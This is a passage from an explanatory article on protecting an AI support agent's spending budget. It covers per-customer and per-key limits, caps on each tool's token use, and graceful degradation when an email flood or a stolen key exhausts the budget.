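A flood of requests from strangers can then shut off the agent only for other strangers. The desk should identify customers by their login, because anyone can forge the sender's address on an email. If a customer legitimately needs more than $10 on a bad day, a person can take over or raise that customer's limit without affecting anyone else.

Each program should have its own key with its own limit, set at the gateway or the provider. If the support desk's key has a $500 daily limit, a thief who uses the full rate limit will exhaust it in about eight minutes. That takes the support agent offline too, but the other programs keep running, and the desk can cancel the key and issue a new one. If all the programs shared one key, the company would have to replace it everywhere before any could safely resume.

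A limit on each outside tool works the same way. If a parcel-tracking service normally adds 2,000 tokens to a run and suddenly adds 20,000 to every run, the harness can disable that service and tell the agent to continue without it. The desk loses its parcel lookups for a while, but the agent can still answer other questions. Without this limit, the tool could push run after run to its cap, and the desk would have to shut off the agent to stop it.

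Zhang and colleagues add a rule that when several limits apply, the strictest one takes effect, and people with less authority may tighten a limit but not loosen it. For example, a customer could set a lower cap for a job but couldn't raise the company's cap.

A large enough attack can use up the total budget despite these limits. OWASP recommends that a service under heavy load keep some of its functions running. When the desk's budget runs out, the harness could start no new runs, send customers a fixed acknowledgement without calling a model, and queue their tickets for staff.

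Raising the limit during the attack gains little, because another 167 emails would use up another $500. Raising it makes sense once staff have blocked the attacker's messages. If 100 routine, honest tickets are still to come that night, the agent can answer them for about $25, while staff would cost $1,200, at $12 per ticket. The desk can also keep a small separate budget for urgent reports from signed-in customers, such as reports of a security breach, so that a flood of ordinary tickets can't use it up.
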